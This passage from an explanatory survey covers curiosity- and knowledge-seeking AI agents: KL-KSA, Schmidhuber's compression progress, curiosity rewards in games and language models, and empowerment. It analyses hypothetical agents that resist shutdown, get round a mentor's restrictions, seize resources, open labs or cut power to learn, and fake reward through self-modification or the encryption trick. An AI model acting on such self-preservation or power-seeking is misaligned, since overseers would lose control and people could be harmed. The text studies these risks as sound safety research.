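Orseau and colleagues also proved that KL-KSA learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. AIXI has no such guarantee. If it settles on the left of two levers, it will learn to predict that lever accurately but may be wrong about the right one forever. KL-KSA seeks information rather than reward, so it has a reason to follow any available plan that would teach it something. When no such plan remains, it can predict the result of every plan, including those it never carries out.

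The agent may still never become certain which environment it is in. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) gives the example of the hypothesis that emeralds are green but will turn blue after next Tuesday. No experiment can rule this out before Tuesday, and there is a similar hypothesis for every later date.

Orseau and colleagues' other main result is that KL-KSA avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps. An agent whose only goal is to predict correctly, such as Ring and Orseau's prediction seeker, might enter such a trap because every observation there would be the same. KL-KSA's objective is to reduce its uncertainty, so it gains nothing from a trap it already understands.

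### Knowledge seekers in a gridworld

Aslanides, Leike and Hutter (2017), in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, built working approximations of these agents and compared them in small mazes. Most tests used a 10-by-10 grid. The agent could move in four directions or stand still, and it observed only which of the four neighboring tiles were walls. One tile held a dispenser that gave a reward of 100 with probability 0.75 each time the agent was on it. Apart from the rewards, it looked like any empty tile. The agents couldn't compute an ideal plan, so before each move they simulated 600 possible futures, six steps ahead. Aslanides and colleagues ran each agent 50 times and scored the knowledge seekers by how much of the maze they explored.

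In another version of the experiment, the agent knew the layout of the maze from the start and had to find only the dispenser. There were at most 100 possible locations, so there were at most about 6.6 bits of information to learn. Once an agent found the dispenser, it could predict everything except the random payouts. Both entropy seekers stayed at the dispenser to watch them. KL-KSA wandered at random because it had no more information to gain, and it ended up exploring slightly more of the maze.

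In the other version, the contents of each tile were a separate unknown. All three agents explored more, and KL-KSA explored considerably more. In one run it found the dispenser at step 36, moved on, and had explored more than 90% of the maze by step 440. A version of AIXI largely stopped exploring after about 150 steps.

In his thesis, Aslanides also tested the agents with a source of pure noise. Both entropy seekers got "hooked on noise" and did not explore, while KL-KSA explored normally. More surprisingly, the entropy seekers collected more reward in a random gridworld than an agent built to maximize reward. Aslanides had no good explanation for the reward seeker's low reward, but the entropy seekers' high reward is easier to explain, since the object that dispensed it was also what they most sought to observe.

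These experiments confirm the theory's prediction about noise but provide little evidence about power-seeking. The mazes contained no other agents, resources or threats, so a knowledge seeker couldn't have sought control over anything even if that would have helped it learn.

### Can an agent fake knowledge?

In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview published by the AI safety research nonprofit MIRI, Orseau argues that an agent can't fake new knowledge as it can fake reward, because it already knows whatever it would put into the environment. He thinks, though he is "not 100% sure", that knowledge seeking may be the only non-trivial goal with this property.

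For KL-KSA this follows from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the weight of each hypothesis by $\nu(e)/\xi(e)$. That ratio is always 1 when the agent decides what it will observe, so the weights don't change. The reward seeker in Aslanides's thesis has no such protection. Its maze contained a tile that let it modify itself so that every observation was maximally rewarding. It searched for the dispenser normally until this tile came within its planning range of six steps, then went straight to the tile and ignored everything else.

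The argument does not protect the entropy seeker, which can fake what it values by tossing a coin. Orseau accepts this about his 2011 agent, which might stare at a detuned television forever, and says one could well regard that as self-delusion. An entropy seeker with no television would have a reason to build one. An agent can therefore fake novelty or surprise, but not information about the environment.

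The argument also assumes that the agent remembers what it has learned. In the same interview, Orseau describes work with Ring on environments that can rewrite an agent's memory, and says that the agent would generally find it difficult to notice. Suppose an agent learns 10 bits, loses them and learns them again. If it scores each step by the change in entropy, as in the formula for KL-KSA above, the loss subtracts 10 bits and the total is 10. But some designs score the divergence of the new beliefs from the old ones. This has the same expected value for an agent that never forgets, but it is never negative, so an agent that forgets would count the same knowledge twice and could fake learning by erasing its memory.

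Orseau draws two further conclusions from replacing reward with knowledge:

- The agent no longer has to choose between exploring and exploiting what it already knows, because exploring is its goal. Orseau describes this as unifying epistemic rationality, which concerns having true beliefs, with instrumental rationality, which concerns achieving goals.
- An agent can be fully autonomous. The 2014 journal version, *Universal knowledge-seeking agents*, suggests that AIXI's need for a teacher arguably makes it an incomplete definition of general intelligence.

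The price of this autonomy is that people can't steer the agent through its rewards.

### Adding curiosity to a reward seeker

Tor Lattimore's BayesExp combines exploration with reward maximization. It normally maximizes reward, but whenever the information it could gain exceeds a threshold, it acts like KL-KSA for a while. The threshold falls over time.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, developed a more gradual version, the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner, or Inq. At each step Inq considers "expeditions", plans of $m$ steps that would teach it as much as possible. It takes the next action of such an expedition with probability

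$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta\, V^{IG}\right\}$$

where $V^{IG}$ is the expected information gain and $\eta$ is a constant. The rest of the time it maximizes reward. It never commits itself to an expedition, and has to choose it again at random at every step. For three steps the cap is 1/36, so Inq completes any particular expedition of that length at most once in about 47,000 attempts. This sounds wasteful, but if Inq were often locked into long expeditions, its reward would keep collapsing.

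Cohen and colleagues proved that Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal for reward in every computable environment, provided it doesn't become more and more farsighted with age. Nobody had known whether any agent could do this. The proof uses the fact that an agent whose initial beliefs have finite entropy has only a finite amount to learn. Inq's expected information gain therefore shrinks toward zero, and it explores less and less. By the time it rarely explores, it can predict the results of any course of action well enough to choose the best.

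They also note that asymptotic optimality guarantees little. An agent that destroys itself on the first step and receives zero reward from then on is also asymptotically optimal, because no other policy would do better from that position.

### Why trying everything is fatal

In a later paper, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) consider any agent that is guaranteed to be strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments. They prove that, under one assumption about the true environment, every event the agent could cause will, with probability 1, either happen or become permanently out of reach. One such event is the agent's own destruction. If it becomes out of reach, they call the agent incapacitated, because a capable agent in the real world would normally have some way to destroy itself.

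The assumption is that the agent is not in "heaven", meaning that no sequence of actions leads to nearly maximal reward forever. The proof then has two steps:

1. **The agent must try everything again and again.** Take some course of action, such as jumping off a cliff, and suppose the agent gives it up after nine attempts. There is a computable environment that matches the true one exactly until the tenth jump, after which every reward is maximal. The agent can't tell the two apart, so it would give up in that environment as well and would miss out on heaven forever. But its guarantee covers all computable environments, so it can't give up after nine jumps, or after any other number.
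2. **Repeated risks add up to certainty.** If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 100 attempts is at most 37%, and of surviving 1,000 at most 0.004%. The agent makes infinitely many attempts for as long as it has the opportunity.

As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tested it, but it bothered him that he might be missing something enormous. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to test the possibility by jumping.

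A slightly weaker result holds for agents whose performance becomes optimal only on average over time, such as BayesExp. Cohen and colleagues add that every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time, including Inq, reaches the same outcome even without the assumption about heaven.

Cohen and colleagues' result does not apply to AIXI, because AIXI is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In their example, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing at first but may start giving 1 at some unknown time. Early on, the agent should test the second action, since a single test raises its expected value from 0.5 to about 0.59. If a test at step 100 fails, the chance that the action will ever give a reward falls to about 1%. Another test would then be worth at most 0.46, so the agent does better to take the 0.5. Cohen and colleagues call AIXI's caution reasonable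 in light of their result. A knowledge seeker would keep testing the second action, because it has no reward to give up and the first action teaches it nothing.

### Does KL-KSA really avoid traps?

The theorem doesn't formally contradict the proof that KL-KSA avoids traps, though the two seem to conflict, especially since Inq and BayesExp explore in the same way as KL-KSA. Cohen and colleagues' theorem applies to agents with a guarantee of optimal reward, and KL-KSA doesn't pursue reward. The proof about KL-KSA covers actions that lead to inescapable traps, but doesn't establish what the agent does when an action only might lead to one.

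Suppose a knowledge seeker can still learn 10 bits in the rooms it has access to. A closed door is equally likely to lead to a room with 3 more bits or to a pit where the agent will never observe anything new. Stepping through the door reveals which it is, and the agent gains 1 bit from learning this. Assume the agent values all bits equally, however late they come.

- If it goes through the door first, it expects $1 + \tfrac12(10+3) = 7.5$ bits.
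- If it never goes through, it expects 10 bits.
- If it learns everything else first and then goes through, it expects $10 + 1 + \tfrac12 \times 3 = 12.5$ bits.

The agent's best plan is to leave the dangerous experiment until last. A door it already knew to be a trap would be worth nothing, as Orseau and colleagues' proof implies, but if it is unsure about a door, it postpones going through rather than avoiding it altogether. It needn't learn everything else first, because once it expects fewer than 5 bits from the rest of the world, going through the door immediately is better than never doing so.

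KL-KSA is therefore cautious while it has a lot left to learn and becomes reckless as it runs out of things to learn. It is also guaranteed to be able to predict the consequences of actions it hasn't taken, so if it can't work out what is behind the door by safer means, it has to look.

The order of the experiments also affects everyone else. The pit in this example harms only the agent. If the experiment instead risked a fire that would burn down the building, the only loss the agent would consider is the observations it could no longer make. There would be few of these once it had studied the building thoroughly.

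### Leaving exploration to a mentor

To address the dangers of exploration, Cohen and colleagues designed Mentee, an agent that doesn't explore on its own. It maximizes expected reward according to its current beliefs, but sometimes hands control to a mentor, who might be a person. It does this more often when it expects to learn more about how the world works or how the mentor behaves, much as Inq explores more often when it expects to learn more.

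The probability that Mentee hands control to the mentor provably falls to zero, and in the long run Mentee provably earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. It may earn more, because it can combine what it has seen in ways the mentor never tried. This guarantee is weaker than Inq's, but it doesn't require the agent to try everything.

Mentee was tested in a 10-by-10 gridworld in which each tile had a 20% chance of being a trap that took 30 points from the agent at every step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee did better on average than the mentor, Inq, BayesExp and a third asymptotically optimal agent, while handing control to the mentor on only about 7% of steps. The three asymptotically optimal agents explored until they fell into traps.

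The design makes exploration only as safe as the mentor, and Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that Mentee might still destroy itself while pursuing reward if its beliefs generalize badly. They compare this to childhood, when parents keep the world safe enough that a child may break an arm but not a neck. In a forum discussion of the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one of its authors stated the view behind the design more bluntly: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it."

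A pure knowledge seeker couldn't follow this advice. Mentee can leave exploration to someone else because it has another goal to pursue, but KL-KSA's only goal is to explore. People could restrict KL-KSA to experiments that a mentor approves, but it would then have a reason to get around the restriction whenever it expected to learn more by doing so.

### What a knowledge seeker needs

The formula for information gain has no term for control, resources or the agent's survival. If KL-KSA seeks any of these, it does so because they help it learn, so its power-seeking is instrumental.

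A knowledge seeker's most basic need is to stay in operation. If it is shut down, it loses only the information it still expected to gain. In the gridworld with the known layout, that was at most 6.6 bits, and it fell to zero when the agent found the dispenser. From then on, the agent would have had no reason to resist being switched off. A survival agent in the same maze would lose as much from a shutdown at the end as at the beginning. But in a world as complicated as ours, a knowledge seeker would take far longer to run out of things to learn. Some questions can also be answered only by waiting, so an agent that wants to know whether emeralds will turn blue next Tuesday has a reason to keep running at least until then.

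The agent also needs instruments. With the faulty switch, it gained about 0.53 bits from its first look, and a device that removed the error would have raised this to 1 bit. Better sensors, more of them and the energy to run them all increase what an agent learns per step. The theoretical agent has unlimited computing power, but a real one would want more of that too.

The third need is access to whatever the agent hasn't yet observed, and this need is the most likely to bring it into conflict with people. A knowledge seeker often needs only to look at something, not to own it, and has no further use for an archive once it has read it all. But KL-KSA considers every computable environment, so its curiosity isn't confined to subjects that people want it to study. If it can't infer what a sealed laboratory or a set of private records contains, or how a city would behave without electricity,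 it has a reason to open the laboratory, read the records or cut the power, and to stop anyone who would prevent it.

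## Compression progress and curiosity rewards

KL-KSA has unlimited computing power, so it immediately draws every possible conclusion from an observation. A real agent may record something today and find the pattern in it a week later. Jürgen Schmidhuber's measure of what is interesting, compression progress, counts this later discovery. It is the number of bits the agent saves on its past data by improving its compressor, the program that stores the data in a shorter form.

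### Rewarding a better compressor

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, describes an agent with two parts that run side by side. A controller chooses the actions. A compressor looks for shorter descriptions of everything the agent has done and observed, none of which the agent ever deletes. If $C(p,h)$ is the number of bits that compressor $p$ needs for history $h$, the reward for replacing an old compressor with a new one is

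$$r_{int} = C(p_{old},\,h) - C(p_{new},\,h)$$

Suppose the agent has recorded 1,000 bits that seem random, so storing them takes 1,000 bits. It then finds a 60-bit rule that generates them. The reward is 940, the number of bits saved. The same data give no further reward unless the agent finds an even shorter description.

The compressed length has to include the compressor. Otherwise the agent could copy the 1,000 bits into its compressor and collect almost the full reward without finding any pattern. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, add the bits that describe the model to the bits that describe the data given the model. Memorizing then moves bits from one part of the sum to the other without reducing the total.

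An agent rewarded for compression progress gains nothing from noise or familiar data, because it can't learn to compress either any further. A recording of white noise might take 1,000 bits to store no matter how long the agent studies it, while a recording made in a dark room might take 10 bits from the start and stay at 10. Schmidhuber calls both boring, although information theory assigns the noise the most information of all. In his example, someone choosing a song picks one that is a little unfamiliar and has a pattern they can learn quickly, rather than one they have just heard ten times or one whose rhythm and harmonies are completely strange to them.

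The agent can't always tell in advance which data has a pattern. It has to learn this from experience too, and it may spend some time on noise before it gives up.

A fixed history also limits the total reward. The agent in the example gets 940 bits whether it finds the whole rule at once or in ten steps, because the reductions add up to the difference in length between the first description and the last. To get more reward, it needs new data with patterns it hasn't yet found.

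### Learning from old data

Suppose the 1,000 bits are digits of π. A short program can generate them all, but they pass statistical tests for randomness, and a program that only counts how often digits follow one another will never predict the next one better than chance. An agent that finds the short program while its sensors are off makes a lot of compression progress, but its information gain by KL-KSA's measure is zero because it hasn't observed anything new.

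Herrmann and Schmidhuber describe this kind of learning with a curve. Let $K^r(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints the data $x$ within $r$ steps of computation. As $r$ grows, the length stays the same or falls, and each sudden drop is a discovery that takes that much computation to make. New observations can also cause drops, sometimes in the description length of old data. For example, an agent that learns the law of gravity can shorten its records of every falling apple it has seen.

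A knowledge seeker needs access to whatever it hasn't yet observed. An agent that seeks compression progress can also use new data, but if it has computing power, memory and time, it can earn reward from a large archive for a long time. Schmidhuber points out that the agent's utility, the sum of its rewards until it dies, implicitly accounts for the possibility that it could extend its own life. This agent's interest in self-preservation and in computers is therefore instrumental.

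How much computing power the agent would want depends partly on when it should stop working on a piece of data, which Herrmann and Schmidhuber study. Their stagnation length is the gap between the last drop in the curve and the point the search has reached, measured in bits of model complexity. Under two of the three sets of prior beliefs they consider, the chance of another drop roughly halves with each extra bit of stagnation. After 10 bits it would be about 1 in 1,000, ignoring smaller terms in the formula. Under the third, which gives little weight to programs that take a long time to run, the agent should expect almost no further progress. Experiments with three very simple but universal kinds of computer supported the general trends.

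An agent that followed this rule wouldn't demand the world's computers to solve one stubborn puzzle, since it would do better to move on to something it had recently made progress on. But the rule doesn't limit how many puzzles the agent works on at once, and with twice the computing power it could work on twice as many.

### The encryption objection

According to Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum*, Schmidhuber proposed at the 2009 Singularity Summit that compression progress was the best and most moral utility function for an AI, because it would lead the AI to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied from the audience that the AI could score much higher by building a device that picks a secret key, encrypts a long, perfectly regular stream of bits with it, shows the AI the result, and then reveals the key.

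Suppose the device encrypts a million zeros with a 128-bit key. The result looks random, and the agent needs a million bits to store it. Even if the agent knows that the original data is all zeros, this doesn't help it reproduce the stream without the key. Then the device reveals the key. If a description of the encryption method takes 2,000 bits, the agent can now replace the million bits with 2,128, for a reward of 997,872, compared with 940 for finding the rule in the earlier example.

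The trick depends on a few conditions:

| Version of the trick | Saving when the device reveals the key |
|---|---|
| The device picks a short key, and the agent can't break the code | About 998,000 bits |
| The agent picks the key, and its compressor already knows how to use it | None |
| The agent has unlimited computing power | None, because it finds the short description without help |
| The key is as long as the message | None, because the agent has to store the key instead |

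The second row is the natural reply to Yudkowsky, since an agent can't surprise itself with a secret it already knows. His version avoids this problem because an external device chooses the key. Even an agent that chose its own key might earn the reward, because Schmidhuber's design separates the controller from the compressor. The key would be somewhere in the agent's history, but the compressor would make progress whenever it learned what the key was for. A capable controller could keep giving a slow compressor puzzles to which the controller already had the answers.

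The trick doesn't work on KL-KSA (third row) because that agent would work out the key from the encrypted stream, and could gain at most 128 bits of information from it, however long the stream was. Orseau's argument that an agent can't fake new knowledge therefore doesn't apply to an agent with limited computing power that is rewarded for compression.

Whether the agent can repeat the trick depends on what counts as the compressor. Under one of Schmidhuber's definitions, it is the shortest program the agent has found for its own history. Each new key then leads to a shorter program and earns the agent almost the full reward. But the compressor could also be a general method that the agent applies to any data. Once that method has learned to look for a key and decode the stream, the old compressor does this as well as the new one, so the difference between them, and therefore the reward,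 is zero. To keep earning reward, the agent would have to make the device invent a new kind of code each time.

One possible fix is to penalize the agent for new data. In Schmidhuber's formula, both compressors work on the same history, so a million bits of apparent noise don't reduce the agent's reward when they arrive. With the penalty, the agent would lose a million bits of reward and regain only 997,872, a net loss of 2,128. However, the penalty would also apply to every other observation, so the agent would do best to stay in the dark, where it would observe little that is new.

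The objection also affects how much power the agent would want. A stream twice as long earns about twice the reward, so the agent could use more memory, faster input and the energy to run them, without any obvious limit. People wouldn't add to the reward, and they might want the computers for something else. The formula doesn't reward control itself, so the agent would seek these resources as a means to more reward, but it would have the same motive to seek them as an agent that wanted to make paperclips.

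In a 2016 talk included in MIRI's *AI Alignment*, Yudkowsky used the episode to argue more broadly that a designer imagining how an AI might score well tends to think only of attractive options, such as science and art, while the AI searches every option it can find. In *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2011) draws the lesson that no simple goal will be enough and that an AI would have to learn human values in detail.

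Schmidhuber's 2008 paper presents curiosity mostly as a help to agents that also have an outside reward. He writes that the real goal of many systems is to solve problems people give them, and that curiosity should be built in because it saves computing time when rewards are rare. An agent that earned most of its reward from useful work would have less reason to build Yudkowsky's device, though how much less would depend on the weight its designers gave to curiosity. The paper also sets aside the possibility that curiosity might "kill the cat".

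### What Schmidhuber expects curious machines to want with people

Schmidhuber has often said that people have little to fear from such machines. The Hindu headlined its 2017 interview with him *AIs won’t really rule us, they will be very interested in us*. In remarks collected in organism.earth's *All quotes from Jürgen Schmidhuber*, he predicts that AI scientists will be "super interested" in how they emerged from human civilization. In a later interview, as summarized by the podcast index VoiceRank, he argued that this fascination with their origins would motivate them to protect life.

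In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Juergen Schmidhuber*, Schmidhuber says that AIs will be fascinated by life at first but will lose interest once they understand it, as anyone does with things they understand. He expects other AIs to then become their most interesting source of information. He made a similar prediction in BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, where he compared people to ants. He said that people are smarter than ants and not very interested in them, but don't kill them all for that reason, and that there are still a great many ants.

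The prediction that interest will fade follows directly from his definition. A fully compressed history of humanity pays nothing more, just as the 1,000 bits pay nothing after the agent finds the rule. But the protection doesn't follow so easily:

- An agent that keeps all its data can go on studying recordings of people after the people are gone. It would need living people only for data that it couldn't get from its records or from a simulation.
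- Like a knowledge seeker, the agent might learn most about a society from experiments that damage it.
- Ants survive people's lack of interest partly because they are small and numerous and live in places that people don't need. When people want to build a house on top of an anthill, their lack of interest doesn't protect the ants.

The last point matters because Schmidhuber also expects AIs to spread through the solar system, the galaxy and eventually the rest of the visible universe. He may be right that most of what they want is in space, but that is a claim about where resources are and doesn't follow from curiosity. An AI that was indifferent to people might still start with the resources nearest to it.

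### Curious agents in video games

Schmidhuber's first curiosity reward, in 1990, was simpler than compression progress. He rewarded the agent for prediction error, on the optimistic assumption that a predictor will improve wherever it is wrong. A year later he pointed out that such an agent would concentrate on noise, because its errors stay high there, and he proposed rewarding improvement instead. Improvement is harder to measure because the agent has to test the old and new compressors on its history. The reward may also arrive long after the action that led to it.

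When researchers began to train curious agents with large neural networks, several of them went back to prediction error. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, tested it in the games *Super Mario Bros.* and *Doom*. Their agent turns each picture $s_t$ into a short list of features $\phi(s_t)$, predicts the features of the next picture, and receives a reward proportional to its squared error:

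$$r_t \propto \|\hat\phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_{t+1})\|^2$$

To keep the agent from wasting its curiosity on noise, Pathak and colleagues trained the features on a separate task, inferring the agent's action from the pictures before and after it. Leaves moving in the wind are hard to predict but don't help with this task, so the features tend to leave them out. In one test, the agent still learned to find its way through the *Doom* maze when white noise covered 40% of the picture. An agent that predicted the raw pictures did much worse.

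With no reward from the game, the *Mario* agent learned to get through more than 30% of the first level and to dodge and kill enemies.

*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards, Pathak and colleagues, 2018) extended the experiment to 54 environments, again without rewards from the games. In about three quarters of the Atari games, agents with features like those of the *Mario* agent collected more points than agents that acted at random. With more computing power, the curious agent reached 11 levels of *Super Mario Bros.* When two curious agents played *Pong* against each other, they learned to keep the ball in play, and their rallies eventually became so long that the game's software broke down. Burda and colleagues attribute the high scores partly to how people design games. A player who gets further usually sees something new, so an agent that seeks novelty also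 tends to raise its score.

They also demonstrated the flaw that Schmidhuber had described in 1991. They placed an agent in a three-dimensional maze with a reward at the end and a television on one wall. One of the agent's actions changed the channel and brought up a random picture. The "noisy TV" slowed learning drastically, because the agent could get an endless supply of prediction errors by changing channels. Some agents did reach the exit consistently with enough training.

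The filter that worked against white noise doesn't help here, because it removes things the agent's actions don't affect, and the agent changes the channel itself. The noisy TV shows that such an agent can be attracted to an object it controls even though the object gives it noise rather than influence. The agent will keep pressing the button without any plan to use the picture.

Later in 2018, Burda, Edwards and colleagues tried another measure in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. One neural network, with random weights that never change, turns each picture into a list of numbers. A second network learns to reproduce those numbers, and the agent's reward is the second network's error, which is high for unfamiliar pictures and falls as they become familiar. With this reward added to the game's own, the agent averaged about 8,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, where random exploration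 almost never finds a reward. An average human player scores about 4,700.

Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, class both methods as ways to measure how strange a state is. Strangeness takes little compute to measure, but it isn't the same as learning. A compromise is to train several predictors and reward the agent when they disagree. As Herrmann and Schmidhuber explain, disagreement suggests there is still a pattern to learn. On pure noise, well-trained predictors should all settle on the same average guess, so the reward goes away.

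### Why curious agents avoid dying

Many games tell a learning agent when an episode has ended. Burda and colleagues removed this signal from their large study because agents can use it to learn to play well without being curious. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent that gets the same small reward for every step it stays alive will learn to play well. Without the signal, dying was just another change of scene that returned the agent to the start of the game, but the agents still learned to avoid it.

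Death sends a curiosity-driven agent back to the start of the game, which earns it little reward because it has seen that part most often. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in new territory and 0.1 for each step in familiar territory, and that it is 200 steps into a level, at the edge of what it knows. If it survives and spends the next 200 steps in new territory, it earns 200. If it dies now, it spends those steps getting back to the same place and earns only 20, which is 180 less.

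This is instrumental self-preservation in a trained system, and it developed without anyone rewarding survival. But it depends on where the agent goes when it dies:

- If every restart puts the agent in a level it has never seen, dying costs it nothing. An agent stuck in a dull part of the game would even gain by dying.
- If the agent already knows everything it can reach, the next 200 steps are as dull as the start of the game, and it has no reason to care which of them it sees.
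- If death itself is a rare and unpredictable event, the agent may seek it out. The novelty-seeking humanoid that jumped off a cliff in the experiments of Berseth and colleagues was an agent of this kind.

In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, some of the agents playing *Montezuma's Revenge* began to approach dangerous objects repeatedly once they had collected all the points they knew how to get. They jumped back and forth over a rolling skull and moved in and out between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that because dangerous situations are hard to stay in for long, the agents had seen fewer of them than of safe ones and so found them novel.

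How a programmer treats the end of an episode can also change how cautious a curious agent is. Burda and colleagues considered a player who suspects that there is a secret room but must risk dying in the game to reach it. If her future curiosity reward drops to zero when she dies, she may be too cautious to try. They thought it more realistic to let the reward continue into the next game, so that dying only means replaying the dull beginning. Agents trained this way explored more rooms.

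A physical robot can't restart after it is destroyed, so the first of these two calculations fits it better. Its rewards are prediction errors, which are never negative, so it has a reason to avoid destruction, like AIXI with non-negative rewards. But an agent trained only with restarts will have learned that death returns it to the beginning, and it may take risks that make sense only in a game where it can restart.

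A curious agent might resist or welcome being shut down by a person, depending on what it expects to happen afterward. If it expects to wake up in the same laboratory, with the same tasks and its memory intact, it loses a little time. If it expects new tasks, it might welcome shutdown. If it expects its memory to be erased, its response is harder to predict, because everything would become novel again, but the agent experiencing that novelty would have none of its earlier knowledge. Its response would then depend on whether its training gave it any reason to value rewards after the erasure.

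### Curiosity in language-model systems

Curiosity rewards have become useful again because developers increasingly train language models on AI-generated text and problems. Herrmann and Schmidhuber note that a model gets worse if it trains on its own output without selection, a failure known as model collapse. It needs a way to pick out examples it can still learn from. They consider this selection the main unsolved part of a self-improving system, since methods for learning from good examples already work well.

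Researchers have tried several of the measures described so far:

- **Learning progress.** Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, have a language-model agent predict how fast it is improving at each of a large number of goals, and practice the ones where it is improving most. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's theory suggests a different rule, since it finds that how recent the last improvement was matters much more than how large it was.
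- **Uncertainty.** Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE*, add a curiosity bonus when they train language models on mathematics problems. A model earns more for correct answers that it found unlikely and for situations in which its estimates of success disagree. This raised scores on problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, by about 3 points.
- **Bayesian surprise.** This is another name for information gain. Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *Open-ended Scientific Discovery via Bayesian Surprise*, built a system that proposes hypotheses about a set of data, writes the code to test them, and favors lines of inquiry that change a language model's beliefs the most. On 21 sets of data from fields such as biology and economics, it made 5–29% more discoveries that surprised the model than competing methods did. Experts in the relevant fields found about two thirds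 of its discoveries surprising as well.

The problem of faked knowledge also applies to the last system, because a mistake in the code can produce a surprising result. If the model believes that result, its beliefs change as much as they would after a real discovery. Orseau's argument assumed an agent that updates its beliefs perfectly, which a language model doesn't do, so a system that searches hard for surprise may end up finding results produced by such mistakes.

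Another approach is to ask a language model what is interesting. Herrmann and Schmidhuber discuss one such framework, OMNI, which relies on the human judgments that language models have learned from their training data. This works in practice, but they doubt it always will, because what a person would want to learn next may not be what an AI could learn most from. That mismatch could be an advantage for safety. An AI that gets its sense of what is interesting from people is more likely to study what they want it to study, whereas one that follows its own compression progress has no particular reason to.

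None of these studies measured whether the curiosity reward led a system to seek control or resources, and their designs gave the systems few ways to do so. The mathematics models could only write answers, and the discovery system worked on data that people had given it, with a fixed budget for experiments. Herrmann and Schmidhuber tested their theory on strings of symbols. The game experiments came closer to testing this because the agents could lose lives, but no game let them get more memory or prevent a reset. There is therefore experimental evidence that curiosity can lead to self-preservation, but these systems provide none about whether it also leads agents to seek control or resources.

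That evidence would be easier to get from systems that decide how much computing to use. Herrmann and Schmidhuber's curve applies to a language model's step-by-step reasoning, where each further step takes computing time and may make the right answer easier to find. It also applies to training, which uses far more computing. If a curious system could choose between finishing within its computing budget and asking for more, researchers could record how often it asked and how it responded to a refusal. The question will become more practical if Schmidhuber is right in *Recursive Self-Improvement (RSI) Since 1987* (2026) that full self-improvement will need physical hardware that improves itself, as well as software that does. A curious system that could build its own computers would have a direct way to turn resources into compression progress.

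## Empowerment: measuring how much an agent could do

An agent that maximizes empowerment seeks control because its objective measures control, whereas a curious agent may seek it as a way to learn. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv of the University of Hertfordshire introduced empowerment in 2005 in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered*. They summarized the idea as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They wanted a single quantity that any agent, whatever its body and surroundings, could use to judge which situations are good to be in when it has no particular task.

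### A message from the agent to itself

Suppose an agent carries out a sequence of $n$ actions and then reads its sensor once. If the reading reveals a lot about which sequence the agent chose, the agent has a lot of control over what it senses. Klyubin and colleagues treat this as a communication channel, in which the actions are the message and the later observation is the signal that arrives. The agent's $n$-step empowerment in situation $s$ is the capacity of that channel:

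$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a_1\ldots a_n)} I(A_1\ldots A_n;\,O_n \mid s)$$

Here $O_n$ is the observation after the last action, and the maximum runs over every way of choosing action sequences at random.

*Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (Kiefer, 2025) describes the mutual information in this formula as a combination of variety and controllability. The mutual information is high when the agent could end up with many different observations and its actions determine which one it gets.

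In a world without randomness, an agent's actions completely determine what it observes. Its empowerment is then the logarithm of the number of different observations it can bring about in $n$ steps (Salge, Glackin and Polani's 2013 review, *Empowerment*). Actions with the same result count only once. An agent with 3 bits of empowerment can choose among eight outcomes, and an agent with 0 bits will observe the same thing whatever it does.

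### A grid worked by hand

Imagine a robot on a floor of square tiles that can move at each step to one of the four neighboring tiles or stay where it is. If it tries to move into a wall, it stays put. Its only sensor reports its position, so its empowerment depends on how many tiles it can reach in $n$ steps. On an open floor, that number is $2n^2+2n+1$.

| Position | 1 step | 2 steps | 5 steps |
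|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of an open floor | 5 tiles, 2.32 bits | 13 tiles, 3.70 bits | 61 tiles, 5.93 bits |
| Corner of a large room | 3 tiles, 1.58 bits | 6 tiles, 2.58 bits | 21 tiles, 4.39 bits |
| Middle of a long corridor | 3 tiles, 1.58 bits | 5 tiles, 2.32 bits | 11 tiles, 3.46 bits |
| Center of a locked 3-by-3 room | 5 tiles, 2.32 bits | 9 tiles, 3.17 bits | 9 tiles, 3.17 bits |

The ranking depends on how far ahead the robot looks. If it looks one step ahead, the locked room ranks equal to the open floor, because the walls are just out of reach. If it looks five steps ahead, the locked room ranks lowest of the four positions.

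Now suppose the locked room has a door in the middle of one wall, with open floor outside. If someone unlocks the door, the robot can reach 27 tiles in five steps instead of 9, and its empowerment rises from 3.17 to 4.75 bits. This happens as soon as the door is unlocked, even though the robot has no task outside and may never go through.

### Only what the agent can sense

Klyubin and colleagues also put a box on the open floor and calculated the robot's five-step empowerment around it. If the robot can push the box and sense where it is, its empowerment rises from 5.93 bits far from the box to as much as 7.79 bits close to it, which corresponds to about 220 combinations of positions for the robot and the box. If the robot can't sense the box, its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere, as if there were no box, even though it can still push the box in exactly the same ways.

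*Empowerment*, a second paper from 2005 by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, sets out the idea in more detail. It gives the example of a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives any result, directly or indirectly, this ability doesn't count toward the patient's empowerment.

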